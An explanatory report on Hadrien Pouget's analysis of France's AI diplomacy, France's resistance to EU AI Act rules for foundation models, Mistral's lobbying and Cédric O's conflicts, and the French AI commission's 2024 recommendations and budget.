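# Hadrien Pouget on France's AI policy, Mistral and national champions

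## Who is Hadrien Pouget, and what did he argue about France?

Hadrien Pouget is a researcher in AI policy and a former associate fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. According to his Carnegie staff biography, *Hadrien Pouget*, he studied computer science at Oxford, worked there as a research assistant testing and evaluating machine learning systems, and took a master's degree in technology policy at Cambridge. In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues took programs that had learned to act by trial and error, ranked their decisions by importance, and replaced the unimportant ones with a default action to see how much performance suffered. At Carnegie he worked mainly on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and on the technical standards meant to turn its general demands into concrete steps for companies. He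 put together the first version of a public guide to that process, *Standard Setting* (2022), which two other specialists updated in 2025.

*France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) appeared on 24 July 2024, about half a year before Paris was due to host an international summit on AI. In it, Pouget argued that France was playing down the dangers that the US and UK had put at the centre of the discussion. In his account, France suspected that talk of those dangers was helping to justify rules that would keep AI in the hands of a few mostly American companies. He thought the French had an appealing message but had not yet made a good enough case for it.

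### Foundation models and the making of the AI Act

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can use to build many different applications. GPT-4 is one, and ChatGPT is an application that OpenAI built on it. The final AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains why such models fit badly into European product law. A manufacturer normally starts from a product's intended use. It lists the harms that could follow from that use or from foreseeable misuse, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and reduces those that are too great. But GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text, can give medical advice or run a job interview, and each use calls for different checks. Pouget and Zuhdi argued that without a particular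 use in view, discussion drifts towards generic dangers such as hate speech or leaked personal data, and much of the work falls to "downstream" developers, who build on a model they did not make and may be unable to fix.

Lawmakers therefore had to decide whether to place duties on the maker of the model, the company that sells an application, or both. Pouget was not confident that technical standards would settle the matter for them. In a ChinaTalk podcast conversation, published as a transcript in *TikTok Live Show + AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), he said the worst outcome would be standards that inspire too much confidence based on a limited set of measurements.

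An EU law starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The Council, in which national governments sit, and the elected Parliament each agree on their own amendments. Negotiators from all three then meet behind closed doors in a trilogue, and the Council and Parliament must both approve the result. France influences a draft mainly through its seat in the Council. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council agreed its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a scholarly article on the law. Pouget's commentary came out twelve days later, when France had already fought over the law and was about to be bound by it.

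### The Bletchley summit

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters, in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a joint declaration on the opening day. France was one of the signatories.

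*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* affirms that companies developing unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluation. It also encourages developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, above all to prevent misuse and problems of control. This passage imposes no obligations. Pouget considered voluntary commitments by leading AI companies and new national AI Safety Institutes the most substantial policies to come out of this framing.

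A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies. France is among the countries, but China is not. Mistral AI, a French startup, is listed with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Why France resisted, in Pouget's account

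France had endorsed the frontier-risk agenda twice in two days. Later that month, it tried to loosen the AI Act's rules for the models that agenda concerned. Pouget based his commentary on this mismatch. France had long championed EU digital regulation, he wrote, yet it "almost sank" the AI Act when it sought to weaken new restrictions on powerful systems. It also signed international statements about grave threats to humanity while playing down those threats.

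"Almost sank" fairly describes the stakes, but France did not act alone. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, reported that Germany, France and Italy had jointly thrown the talks into disarray by rejecting binding rules for foundation models. Meyer rated the chance of the law slipping into 2024 as "pretty high", and European elections that June would have left little time to save it.

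To explain the behaviour, Pouget turned to a report by the French AI commission, an expert group that the government had appointed in September 2023 and whose leadership overlapped with that of the coming Paris summit. He read the commission as largely dismissing frontier risks as hype. He also read it as suspecting, sometimes explicitly and sometimes implicitly, that others were using those risks to legitimise barriers to entry, meaning costs or conditions that established firms can absorb and newcomers cannot. If safety rules work that way, they concentrate development in the companies that already dominate, which are largely American.

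His evidence for the motive is a document by government-appointed experts, which he called "a window into France's concerns". It is reasonable evidence of how people close to the government were thinking, but weaker evidence of what motivated French negotiators in Brussels, since the commission reported in March 2024, after the deal. Pouget hedged accordingly, writing that the French vision "appears at least in part" designed to oppose what he called the securitisation of AI by the United States and Britain. Securitisation means treating a subject as a security matter, which then justifies restrictions on it.

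He illustrated the suspicion with an American measure on cloud computing. Many AI developers rent machines from cloud companies, the largest of which are American. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 sought to make US providers tell the government when a foreign customer uses their machines to train a powerful model. The Department of Commerce (2024) published draft regulations on 29 January 2024, covering large models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* ("know your customer") would also require providers to verify who their foreign customers are, keep records on them, and make foreign resellers do the same.

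Pouget reported that the French commission saw all this as an attempt to slow down foreign AI development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination, though an American official could describe it as a precaution against cyberattacks. He did not endorse the commission's reading. He added, somewhat dryly, that the commission was "apparently unimpressed" by the reporting duties the American government had placed on its own AI companies.

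His aside weakens the charge that Washington was singling out foreigners, but does not fully answer it. American developers report training runs to their own government, while a French developer renting American servers would have its plans disclosed to a foreign one. Espionage therefore remains a concern even though American firms file reports too.

Pouget also overstated the measure's legal force when he wrote that the order "requires" cloud providers to report. According to *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, the January draft imposed no immediate obligations and only opened a comment period, which ran to 29 April 2024. President Trump overturned the underlying AI order in 2025, according to AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect* (2026). The example still supports Pouget's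 argument, because the French commission was reacting to what the US government evidently intended, but it is poor evidence that such rules had yet restricted anyone.

Pouget stayed neutral on whether the dangers are real. He wrote that reasonable people can disagree about how severe and how imminent the risks from frontier models are, and that the key geopolitical issue is the regulation that follows from them. This let him explain the French position without endorsing it. But the two questions are harder to separate than he suggested, because whether France was right to resist depends a good deal on how serious the risks are. If a frontier model could plausibly help someone carry out a biological attack, a safety rule may be justified even if it happens to favour big incumbents. If the danger is mostly hype, the same rule gives those companies an undeserved advantage.

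### What France offered, and why others might listen

France promoted openness and innovation as an alternative to securitisation. Pouget placed this in the Gaullist tradition, named after President Charles de Gaulle, who wanted France to act independently of both superpowers. Macron has repeatedly called for a European "third way" apart from the United States and China. In AI, this means calling for an "open" ecosystem, free of the concentration and network effects that have kept out challengers to American technology companies. (A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it, so the leading product tends to stay ahead.) Pouget noted that Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, and that Paris had backed open-source software as a route to sovereignty for at least a decade. A position held for that long is hard to attribute to the needs of any one company.

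Pouget had talked about companies' openness before, but not France's. In the first part of his ChinaTalk conversation, published as *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), he said that AI companies had been comfortable publishing their research while there was little to sell, because it built their reputation and attracted talent. Once ChatGPT showed that the newest work could make money, he said, they had a natural reason to keep it private. On that view, even if a government supports openness on principle for decades, the companies it relies on to practise it will do so only while it is good for business.

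He judged France "uniquely well-suited" to lead on this message, for reasons that were partly industrial but mostly diplomatic. Mistral had recently been valued at $2 billion and featured open-source AI prominently in its strategy, and Stanford's AI Index for 2024 ranked France third in the world for producing notable models, behind the United States and China. On the diplomatic side, France sits in the G7, the OECD and the EU, among other bodies that shape AI policy, and has looser ties to big technology companies than the United States has. Like most countries, it cannot take the strength of its own AI industry for granted, so it may represent the rest of the world better than Washington does. China and India had found it a more reliable and less judgmental partner, and France and China had issued a joint declaration on AI governance that May. Pouget also claimed, without giving evidence,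 that France's streamlined executive usually keeps domestic politics from derailing its partnerships.

### The conditions he set

An independent stance would not be enough to win France a coalition. Pouget was most critical of France's position on risk, writing that Paris had to go further than "simply denying the current framing". Public and expert opinion both favoured caution. France was also subject to the AI Act, which was set to regulate misuse and loss of control, so its diplomats could hardly dismiss those risks abroad. The European Commission gives chemical and biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control as examples of the "systemic risks" that providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate.

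He wanted an affirmative plan instead of denial, and he saw the start of one in the French commission's report. The commission's members had argued that existential risks should not drive policy, and had stressed the concentration of power over AI, disruption to jobs, and the erasure of languages and cultures. Many governments care more about those problems than about rogue AI. The next step was to show that solving them has little to do with securitisation, or even conflicts with it, and that open ecosystems deal with them better. That is easier to show for languages, because anyone who can download a model can adapt it to a neglected one. It is much less clear how openness would protect jobs, since cheap and widely available models might displace workers faster.

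France also had to show other countries why they should resist securitisation. Otherwise, Pouget warned, they would too readily accept security-focused regulation in exchange for access to the technology, even if that regulation concentrated development in a few places. France had to do this without antagonising its allies, which in his view ruled out going back on what it had already signed. South Korea offered some encouragement when it hosted the interim summit between Bletchley and Paris, because it dropped "safety" from the event's name and added innovation and inclusion as core pillars.

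The remaining condition was that France would have to convince others that its concerns were genuine and "not simply about protecting France's own would-be international AI champions". Pouget and Laux (2023) had already warned about industry influence in *A Letter to the EU's Future AI Office*, calling advisory groups "tempting targets for regulatory capture", in which the regulated industry comes to steer its regulators. Their example was the expert group that the European Commission had set up to assess the need for AI legislation. Many of its 52 members represented industry, and their influence led the group to drop the term "red lines", for uses of AI that the law should ban, from its final document.

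He did not apply that warning to France in 2024. He used the French commission's report as a guide to what the French government thought, without asking who sat on the commission or what they stood to gain. His commentary mentions Mistral once, as proof that France is a credible player, and does not discuss the company's lobbying over the AI Act.

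## Why did France resist rules for foundation models, and how much did Mistral matter?

Pouget attributed France's resistance to suspicion of rules that favour American incumbents. But the strictest rules under discussion in November 2023 would have applied mostly to American companies. Mistral was also lobbying against them, with a former French digital minister as its public affairs adviser.

### From Parliament's proposal to the December deal

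The Commission's 2021 proposal contained nothing on general-purpose AI. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how the Council filled the gap. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency, and the holder drafts its compromise texts. Slovenia went first, in 2021, with a clause that imposed duties only once somebody sold or used a general-purpose system for a purpose the law covered. France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, added some obligations for general-purpose AI that might become part of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk obligations.

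In June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Parliament went further by adding the term "foundation model" to the draft and attaching duties to every such model, whatever its use. The Council worried that this was too broad, so the Commission suggested two tiers as a compromise, a Parliament official told TIME. After a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreement. Under a Spanish presidency draft of 5 November, every developer would have to document its model's performance and limits and show that it respected copyright. Makers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits.

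The agreement broke down within a week. On 9 November, in a Council working group, France, Germany and Italy objected to any regulation of foundation models. The next day Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the law's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%".

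The Council's voting rules gave the three countries this much leverage. A law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of that population, so they needed only one more ally to block the text. By 21 November, Table.Media saw no prospect of a majority for statutory rules.

On 18 November the three governments circulated a "non-paper", the EU's term for an unofficial position document. France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was small, with each developer publishing a model card, a document covering details such as the model's number of parameters, intended uses, limitations, and results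 from bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce sanctions only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting themselves. The three governments also rejected the two-tier approach outright.

Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the joint position was expected to speed up the talks. It had the opposite effect in Parliament, and one official called the position "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Meyer reported Voss's reply that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament wanted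 in the law anyway.

The Commission offered a new text on 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", adopted the idea of model cards, and kept extra duties for models with systemic risk. Systemic risk would at first be judged by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. Negotiators worked from this text and reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December. France and its partners won lighter duties but lost on both main demands, because the rules were binding and had two tiers.

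### Mensch's case against regulating the engine

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, had argued publicly against model rules two days before the joint paper. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine, which he said nobody can regulate "devoid of usage", and to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the language.

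Cédric O, the former minister who advised Mistral, used a similar comparison at a parliamentary hearing in 2026, saying that the law does not regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he also complained that rules based on a model's power apply equally to weather forecasting, drug discovery and cat videos. Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament questioning him, answered that a hammer does not decide where it strikes.

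Her reply was about the algorithms of online platforms, but it also points to a weakness in Mensch's comparison. C gives a programmer no knowledge of how to attack a network, whereas a language model can. Its maker's choices in training and testing therefore affect what a malicious user can do with it.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker also offered an economic reply in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), arguing that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. If a model readily gives dangerous instructions, its maker can fix the fault once, or a thousand companies that build on it can each try to filter the results. Many of those companies are small and, as Pouget and Zuhdi had pointed out, may be unable to repair a model they did not make. Light rules for Mistral could therefore mean heavier burdens for its customers, which is awkward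 for a policy meant to help European startups, since far more of them build on models than train their own.

Hacker also cited a study that put compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs for models trained with about 10^24 FLOP. That suggests Mistral could have afforded stricter rules, though an average is a poor guide to the burden on a newcomer that must hire a lawyer before it has revenue. Mensch's later testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026) supports both points. He said that five of Mistral's 1,000 employees worked on compliance, including data protection and copyright as well as the AI Act. He called this "jouable" (doable) for a company of Mistral's size but thought it would scare off a new entrepreneur, and he said that regulation favours big firms. Pouget found the same suspicion in the French commission's report,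 though by 2026 Mensch counted Mistral among the firms big enough to cope.

### Cédric O's roles

Cédric O advised the French president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, then served as digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. In July 2022 he founded a consultancy, Nopeunteo, and was its sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Through it he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024.

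Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, accused O of a conflict of interest. It said that he had helped launch an open letter against the draft Act, signed by 150 European companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. He and Mensch also sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, publicly told O that former officeholders should stay out of political work on their old portfolios.

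France has an authority for such cases, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which vets the jobs that former ministers take in their first three years out of office. In HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), it allowed the consultancy on several conditions:

- O could not advise or invest in a company if, as a minister, he had supervised it or given opinions on its dealings with the state in the previous three years.
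- Until 20 May 2025 he could not lobby the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs.
- For three years after they stopped working together, he could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former ministerial staff still in public posts.

The authority also suggested, without requiring it, that he consult it before taking on a client or a stake in the digital sector.

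Corporate Europe Observatory overstated HATVP's decision when it wrote that the authority had forbidden O to own shares in tech companies. Mistral did not exist while he was a minister, so he could not have supervised it. HATVP was strict about companies he had dealt with. Its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) barred him from joining the board of the IT group Atos because his office had given opinions on state subsidies for the company.

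The ban on lobbying is the more serious issue. It covered O's old ministries and colleagues but did not name the president's office or the EU institutions, so whether he broke it depends on whom he approached. HATVP confirmed in 2024 that it had opened a file on him. That September, when he wanted to found an education company, it repeated the lobbying limits in its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024). In February 2026, the deputy Philippe Latombe described the case, without naming O, to HATVP's president, Jean Maïa. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean Maïa* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether HATVP could enforce its own conditions.

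O testified under oath on 13 May 2026 before a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. Chatelain suggested that O's position on the AI Act had shifted as he moved from government to Mistral. O replied that his views had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and that the provisions he objected to had entered the text only in September 2023. He also said he favoured tougher rules for some high-risk uses, including products for children, which his new company makes.

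A remark he made in 2022, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, counts against him: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." This does not prove that he changed his mind, since someone can want strict rules for uses of AI and none for models. His chronology is harder to defend, because Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models by June 2023, and the Council had started attaching obligations to general-purpose AI under the French presidency, which overlapped with his last months as minister.

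### What the Act requires of model makers

O also told the inquiry that a developer must ask for an "autorisation" above a certain level of training compute. Articles 51 to 55 of the Act, which set out the rules for general-purpose AI models, do not require permission to train or sell a model. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

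Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is classed as a systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the Commission can change. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

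A common approximation shows where the line falls:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one, and the 6 reflects the operations needed per parameter to process a token and then adjust the model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. The same model would cross the threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

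Two days after the December deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B as an open model. It uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for any one token, so Mistral would have needed to train it on nearly 130 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Mistral Large 2, which came out on the same day as Pouget's commentary in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and would reach the threshold at about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral has not published how many tokens it used, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated the model's training compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on indirect evidence such as Mistral's likely hardware. If that is right, Mistral had built a model above the threshold within eight months of the deal, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025.

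Hacker thought the threshold was far too high. He wrote on Verfassungsblog that only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two others, exceeded it in December 2023. He argued that models trained with a tenth as much compute already posed safety and cybersecurity risks. He also wanted to ban the full release of open models well below the threshold, because users can easily remove their safeguards. Such a ban would have restricted Mistral's strategy at the time much more than anything in the final Act.

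The three governments had wanted a code in place of binding rules, but it ended up as a way of complying with those rules. The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it that summer. Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mensch said in May 2026 that Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, and 3% of that would be €30 million.

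### The Microsoft deal

A national champion is a domestic company that a government supports to help it compete with foreign leaders. Mistral had presented itself as Europe's chance to become independent in AI through open models. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the Act, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and agreed to distribute Mistral's models. Bourgeot pointed out in *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit* that the company's new top model was proprietary.

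*Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) found that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying for looser rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

An overlap in dates does not show that it had. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and €15 million was small next to its $2 billion valuation. But governments had defended Mistral as an alternative to American technology companies, and it now depended on one of those companies to reach customers. Bourgeot added that the EU's concessions had mainly concerned open models, so Mistral's lobbying might end up helping competitors that release open models.

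The final law did not do the damage its opponents had predicted. Mensch told *Le Monde* soon afterwards that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reported that Mensch considered it premature and too focused on technology, but not Europe's biggest problem. The warnings may have been exaggerated, or the lobbying may have worked. Jonas Andrulis, Mensch's counterpart at the German startup Aleph Alpha, took the second view, crediting "significant improvements on the finish line".

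### Lobbying, doctrine or allies?

The case for Mistral's influence rests on access and timing. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Mistral, which had 22 employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded, and that Mistral and another startup, Dust, were invited to dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state announce something based on it the next. This is strong evidence of access, but it is unclear from the quotation whether the announcement concerned the AI Act.

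Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the three countries' position a U-turn. That fits the lobbying explanation, since France had overseen the first obligations for general-purpose AI before Mistral existed. But those obligations applied only to systems that might be put to high-risk uses, while Parliament's applied to the model itself, so France could oppose Parliament's in 2023 without contradicting its 2022 text. That text is also an imperfect guide to what France wanted, because the country holding the presidency is supposed to broker a compromise.

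In his master's thesis, *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, Haziyev (2025) puts more weight on national tradition. He attributes France's approach to its centralised state and pursuit of strategic autonomy, and Germany's more cautious approach to its federal structure and coordinated market economy. This may explain why France wanted European champions, but it does less to explain why France and Germany, with such different traditions, signed the same paper in November 2023.

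Germany also had a company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Aleph Alpha made the same argument for regulating applications instead of models in its lobbying papers. Because the argument was already circulating in Berlin, the resemblance between Mensch's statement and the joint paper is weak evidence that Mistral shaped the text. Italy had no model developer of similar prominence, so its support suggests a broader concern with industrial policy.

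France's rejection of the two tiers suggests that restraining dominant American companies was not its main aim, since the tiers would have placed the heaviest duties on them. France instead proposed a code that would have spared OpenAI along with Mistral. One reason, according to The Decoder, was that the three governments feared that binding only the large, mostly American providers would make smaller European ones look less trustworthy. France may also have believed in regulating how AI is used, or wanted to keep Mistral free of the stricter duties once it grew. Pouget's account of French suspicion towards American dominance does not capture the first or last of these reasons well, because both are about protecting European companies.

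Mistral's lobbying probably affected when and how hard France fought more than whether it objected. Euractiv reported that the opposition started with France and then gained German and Italian support, which suggests that influence in Paris mattered. But France could not have blocked the law alone, and Mistral's connections in Paris do not explain the German and Italian votes that made the threat credible.

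## What did Macron and the French AI commission want instead?

President Macron wanted Europe to have its own AI companies and AI to be open. In March 2024, France's AI commission turned both aims into a spending plan. The commission also played down the frontier risks that Britain and the United States had put first, though less than Pouget's summary suggests.

### Macron's case for European AI

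Macron launched France's first national AI strategy in March 2018. Pouget traced Macron's support for openness to that year, when "openness" mainly meant public data and transparent algorithms because the argument over publishing the parameters of large language models had not yet begun. In an answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale in 2023, the government said the strategy had received €1.5 billion, created four centres of excellence and doubled the number of graduates. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit office, judged that the first phase, up to 2022, had dealt with only some of the issues identified at the start.

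By 2023 Macron was talking about companies. At the VivaTech trade fair that June, his first question came from Arthur Mensch, whose company Mistral was about two months old. French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023) reported that he spent 16 minutes answering and spoke of Britain's "great champions". That week he announced €500 million for research and training centres, which the French government's *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023) described as future European and international leaders.

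The "third way" depends on companies like these, since Europe can hardly take an independent position between the United States and China if it gets all its AI from one of them. In *Discorso di Emmanuel Macron nell'anfiteatro dell'Università Sorbona di Parigi*, a speech on Europe's future, Macron (2024) said that Europe must never be a vassal of the United States. He named AI among five fields in which Europe should lead the world by 2030.

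On 17 November 2023, the day before France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, Macron said he wanted to "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Mensch made the same point in a comparison of a model to an engine that Willison had posted a day earlier. Macron need not have taken the idea from Mensch, because French negotiators had already objected to model rules on 9 November.

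Macron attacked the AI Act again in Toulouse on 11 December, just after the political deal. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) presented this as a rejection of the whole law. His criticism is narrower in the longer quotation in Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder innovation*, where he warned that by regulating faster and harder than its competitors, Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". He was particularly worried that Europe would have the world's strictest rules on foundation models, according to Futu's *Macron warns that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act may …*.

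The Act covers any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, which weakens this argument. OpenAI must follow the same rules there as Mistral. European companies are at a disadvantage only to the extent that they depend more on their home market, while an American rival can launch in the United States first and deal with the EU's rules later.

### Where openness and a champion pull apart

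Open models help with independence because users can run them on their own machines. A French hospital that does so does not have to send patient data to an American company, and no foreign supplier can later withdraw the model. New companies can also adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one. Mistral had no search engine or office software to help it reach customers, so free downloads were a cheap way to become known.

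But free downloads earn nothing directly, and competitors can use them too. A company that needs revenue therefore has good reason to keep its best model proprietary, as Mistral did with Mistral Large in February 2024. Later that year, in the French Ministry of Culture's *France 2030*, the government boasted of models made in France, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral Large. The Llama models were open to almost anyone but belonged to Meta, which has a research laboratory in Paris, while Mistral Large was French but proprietary. Someone who cared most about openness would therefore have preferred a different model from someone who wanted a national champion.

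### Who sat on the commission

The commission's co-chairs were Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. They delivered their findings to Macron on 13 March 2024.

The membership list in the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the official English version, confirms that Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Cédric O, its public affairs adviser, held two of the 15 seats. The members reached their conclusions between September 2023 and February 2024, and O advised Mistral throughout that period, stopping in February 2024.

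The commission described its work as independent of "the executive and legislative powers", a description that doesn't cover independence from industry. Members served in a personal capacity and approved the text by "majority consensus", so readers can't tell from it who argued for what.

Two members could not have dictated the commission's conclusions, and some of the others had different employers' interests to consider. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic of claims that AI could wipe out humanity. Joëlle Barral worked for Google DeepMind, and Franca Salis-Madinier was a trade unionist. Aghion had spent much of his career studying how new firms drive growth by displacing old ones, which gave him a reason to worry about barriers to entry regardless of Mistral. Still, Meta and Mistral both released open models and stood to gain from light rules for them. Pouget's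 main document is therefore poor evidence of what France would have wanted without Mistral.

### What the commission wanted to buy

The 25 recommendations would have cost about €27 billion over five years. The commission gave a figure for each, and these are some of them:

| Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion |
| Digital tools and AI in public services | €5.5 billion |
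| Investment in AI companies and business transformation | €3.6 billion |
| Computing centres | €1 billion |
| Global governance of AI | €300 million |
| Access to cultural heritage data | €35 million |
| Evaluation of AI systems | €15 million |
| Support for open AI | €0 |
| Monitoring of market concentration | €0 |

The commission was readier to spend on European industry than on openness, the principle Pouget thought France should lead on. Its largest single spending item is industrial policy, while openness has no budget of its own, partly because the commission thought open developers mostly needed legal certainty and good data. It did propose an international fund of €500 million a year that would pay for open AI services, among other things.

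They did not ask the state to pick one winner. They doubted that governments could identify the next successful innovation, and proposed a €10 billion investment fund, with €7 billion from companies and €3 billion from the public, to back many firms. Their target for computing power reflects the same approach. They counted in H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and allowed for five companies training foundation models with 2,000 chips each, 50 companies adapting models with 200 each, and 1,000 companies using them with 10 each:

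(5 × 2,000) + (50 × 200) + (1,000 × 10) = 30,000 chips

The estimate of 2,000 chips for a model developer soon looked far too low. Elon Musk's xAI had about 100,000 H100s in one data centre by the end of 2024. At that scale, France would have struggled to support even one company at the frontier, let alone five.

The commission wanted what it called interdependence, in which France would be strong enough in a few parts of the industry to bargain with its foreign suppliers. It rejected self-sufficiency as unaffordable, and was even willing to discuss hosting a large American technology company's computing centre.

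### How fair was Pouget's summary?

Pouget wrote that the commission's report "largely dismisses the risks as hype", which is a fair description of its tone. The first part is called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and the commission compared fears of AI to the old belief that fast trains would blind their passengers. The commission also handled the opposing case carelessly. It described a 2023 statement warning of human extinction, but its footnote cites a different open letter, which asked for a pause in training large models.

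The conclusion is more careful. The members called an existential threat hypothetical and wrote that such prospects "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But they added that these prospects required vigilance, and that France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. In another chapter, they advised readers to prepare for machines that surpass humans in many areas, though they expected this to happen gradually. Pouget's later remark that the report calls existential risks "hypothetical" is closer to the text than "hype".

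The summary also leaves out the commission's most ambitious safety proposal, a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The Bletchley Declaration had contained no obligations. Oddly, a commission that included Mensch and O wanted binding global rules a few months after France had fought binding rules for foundation models in Europe. This may be because global rules would not put European companies at a disadvantage, or because a treaty was too far off to burden anyone yet. The plan allotted €15 million to evaluation, about 0.05% of its total, which suggests that safety was not a priority.

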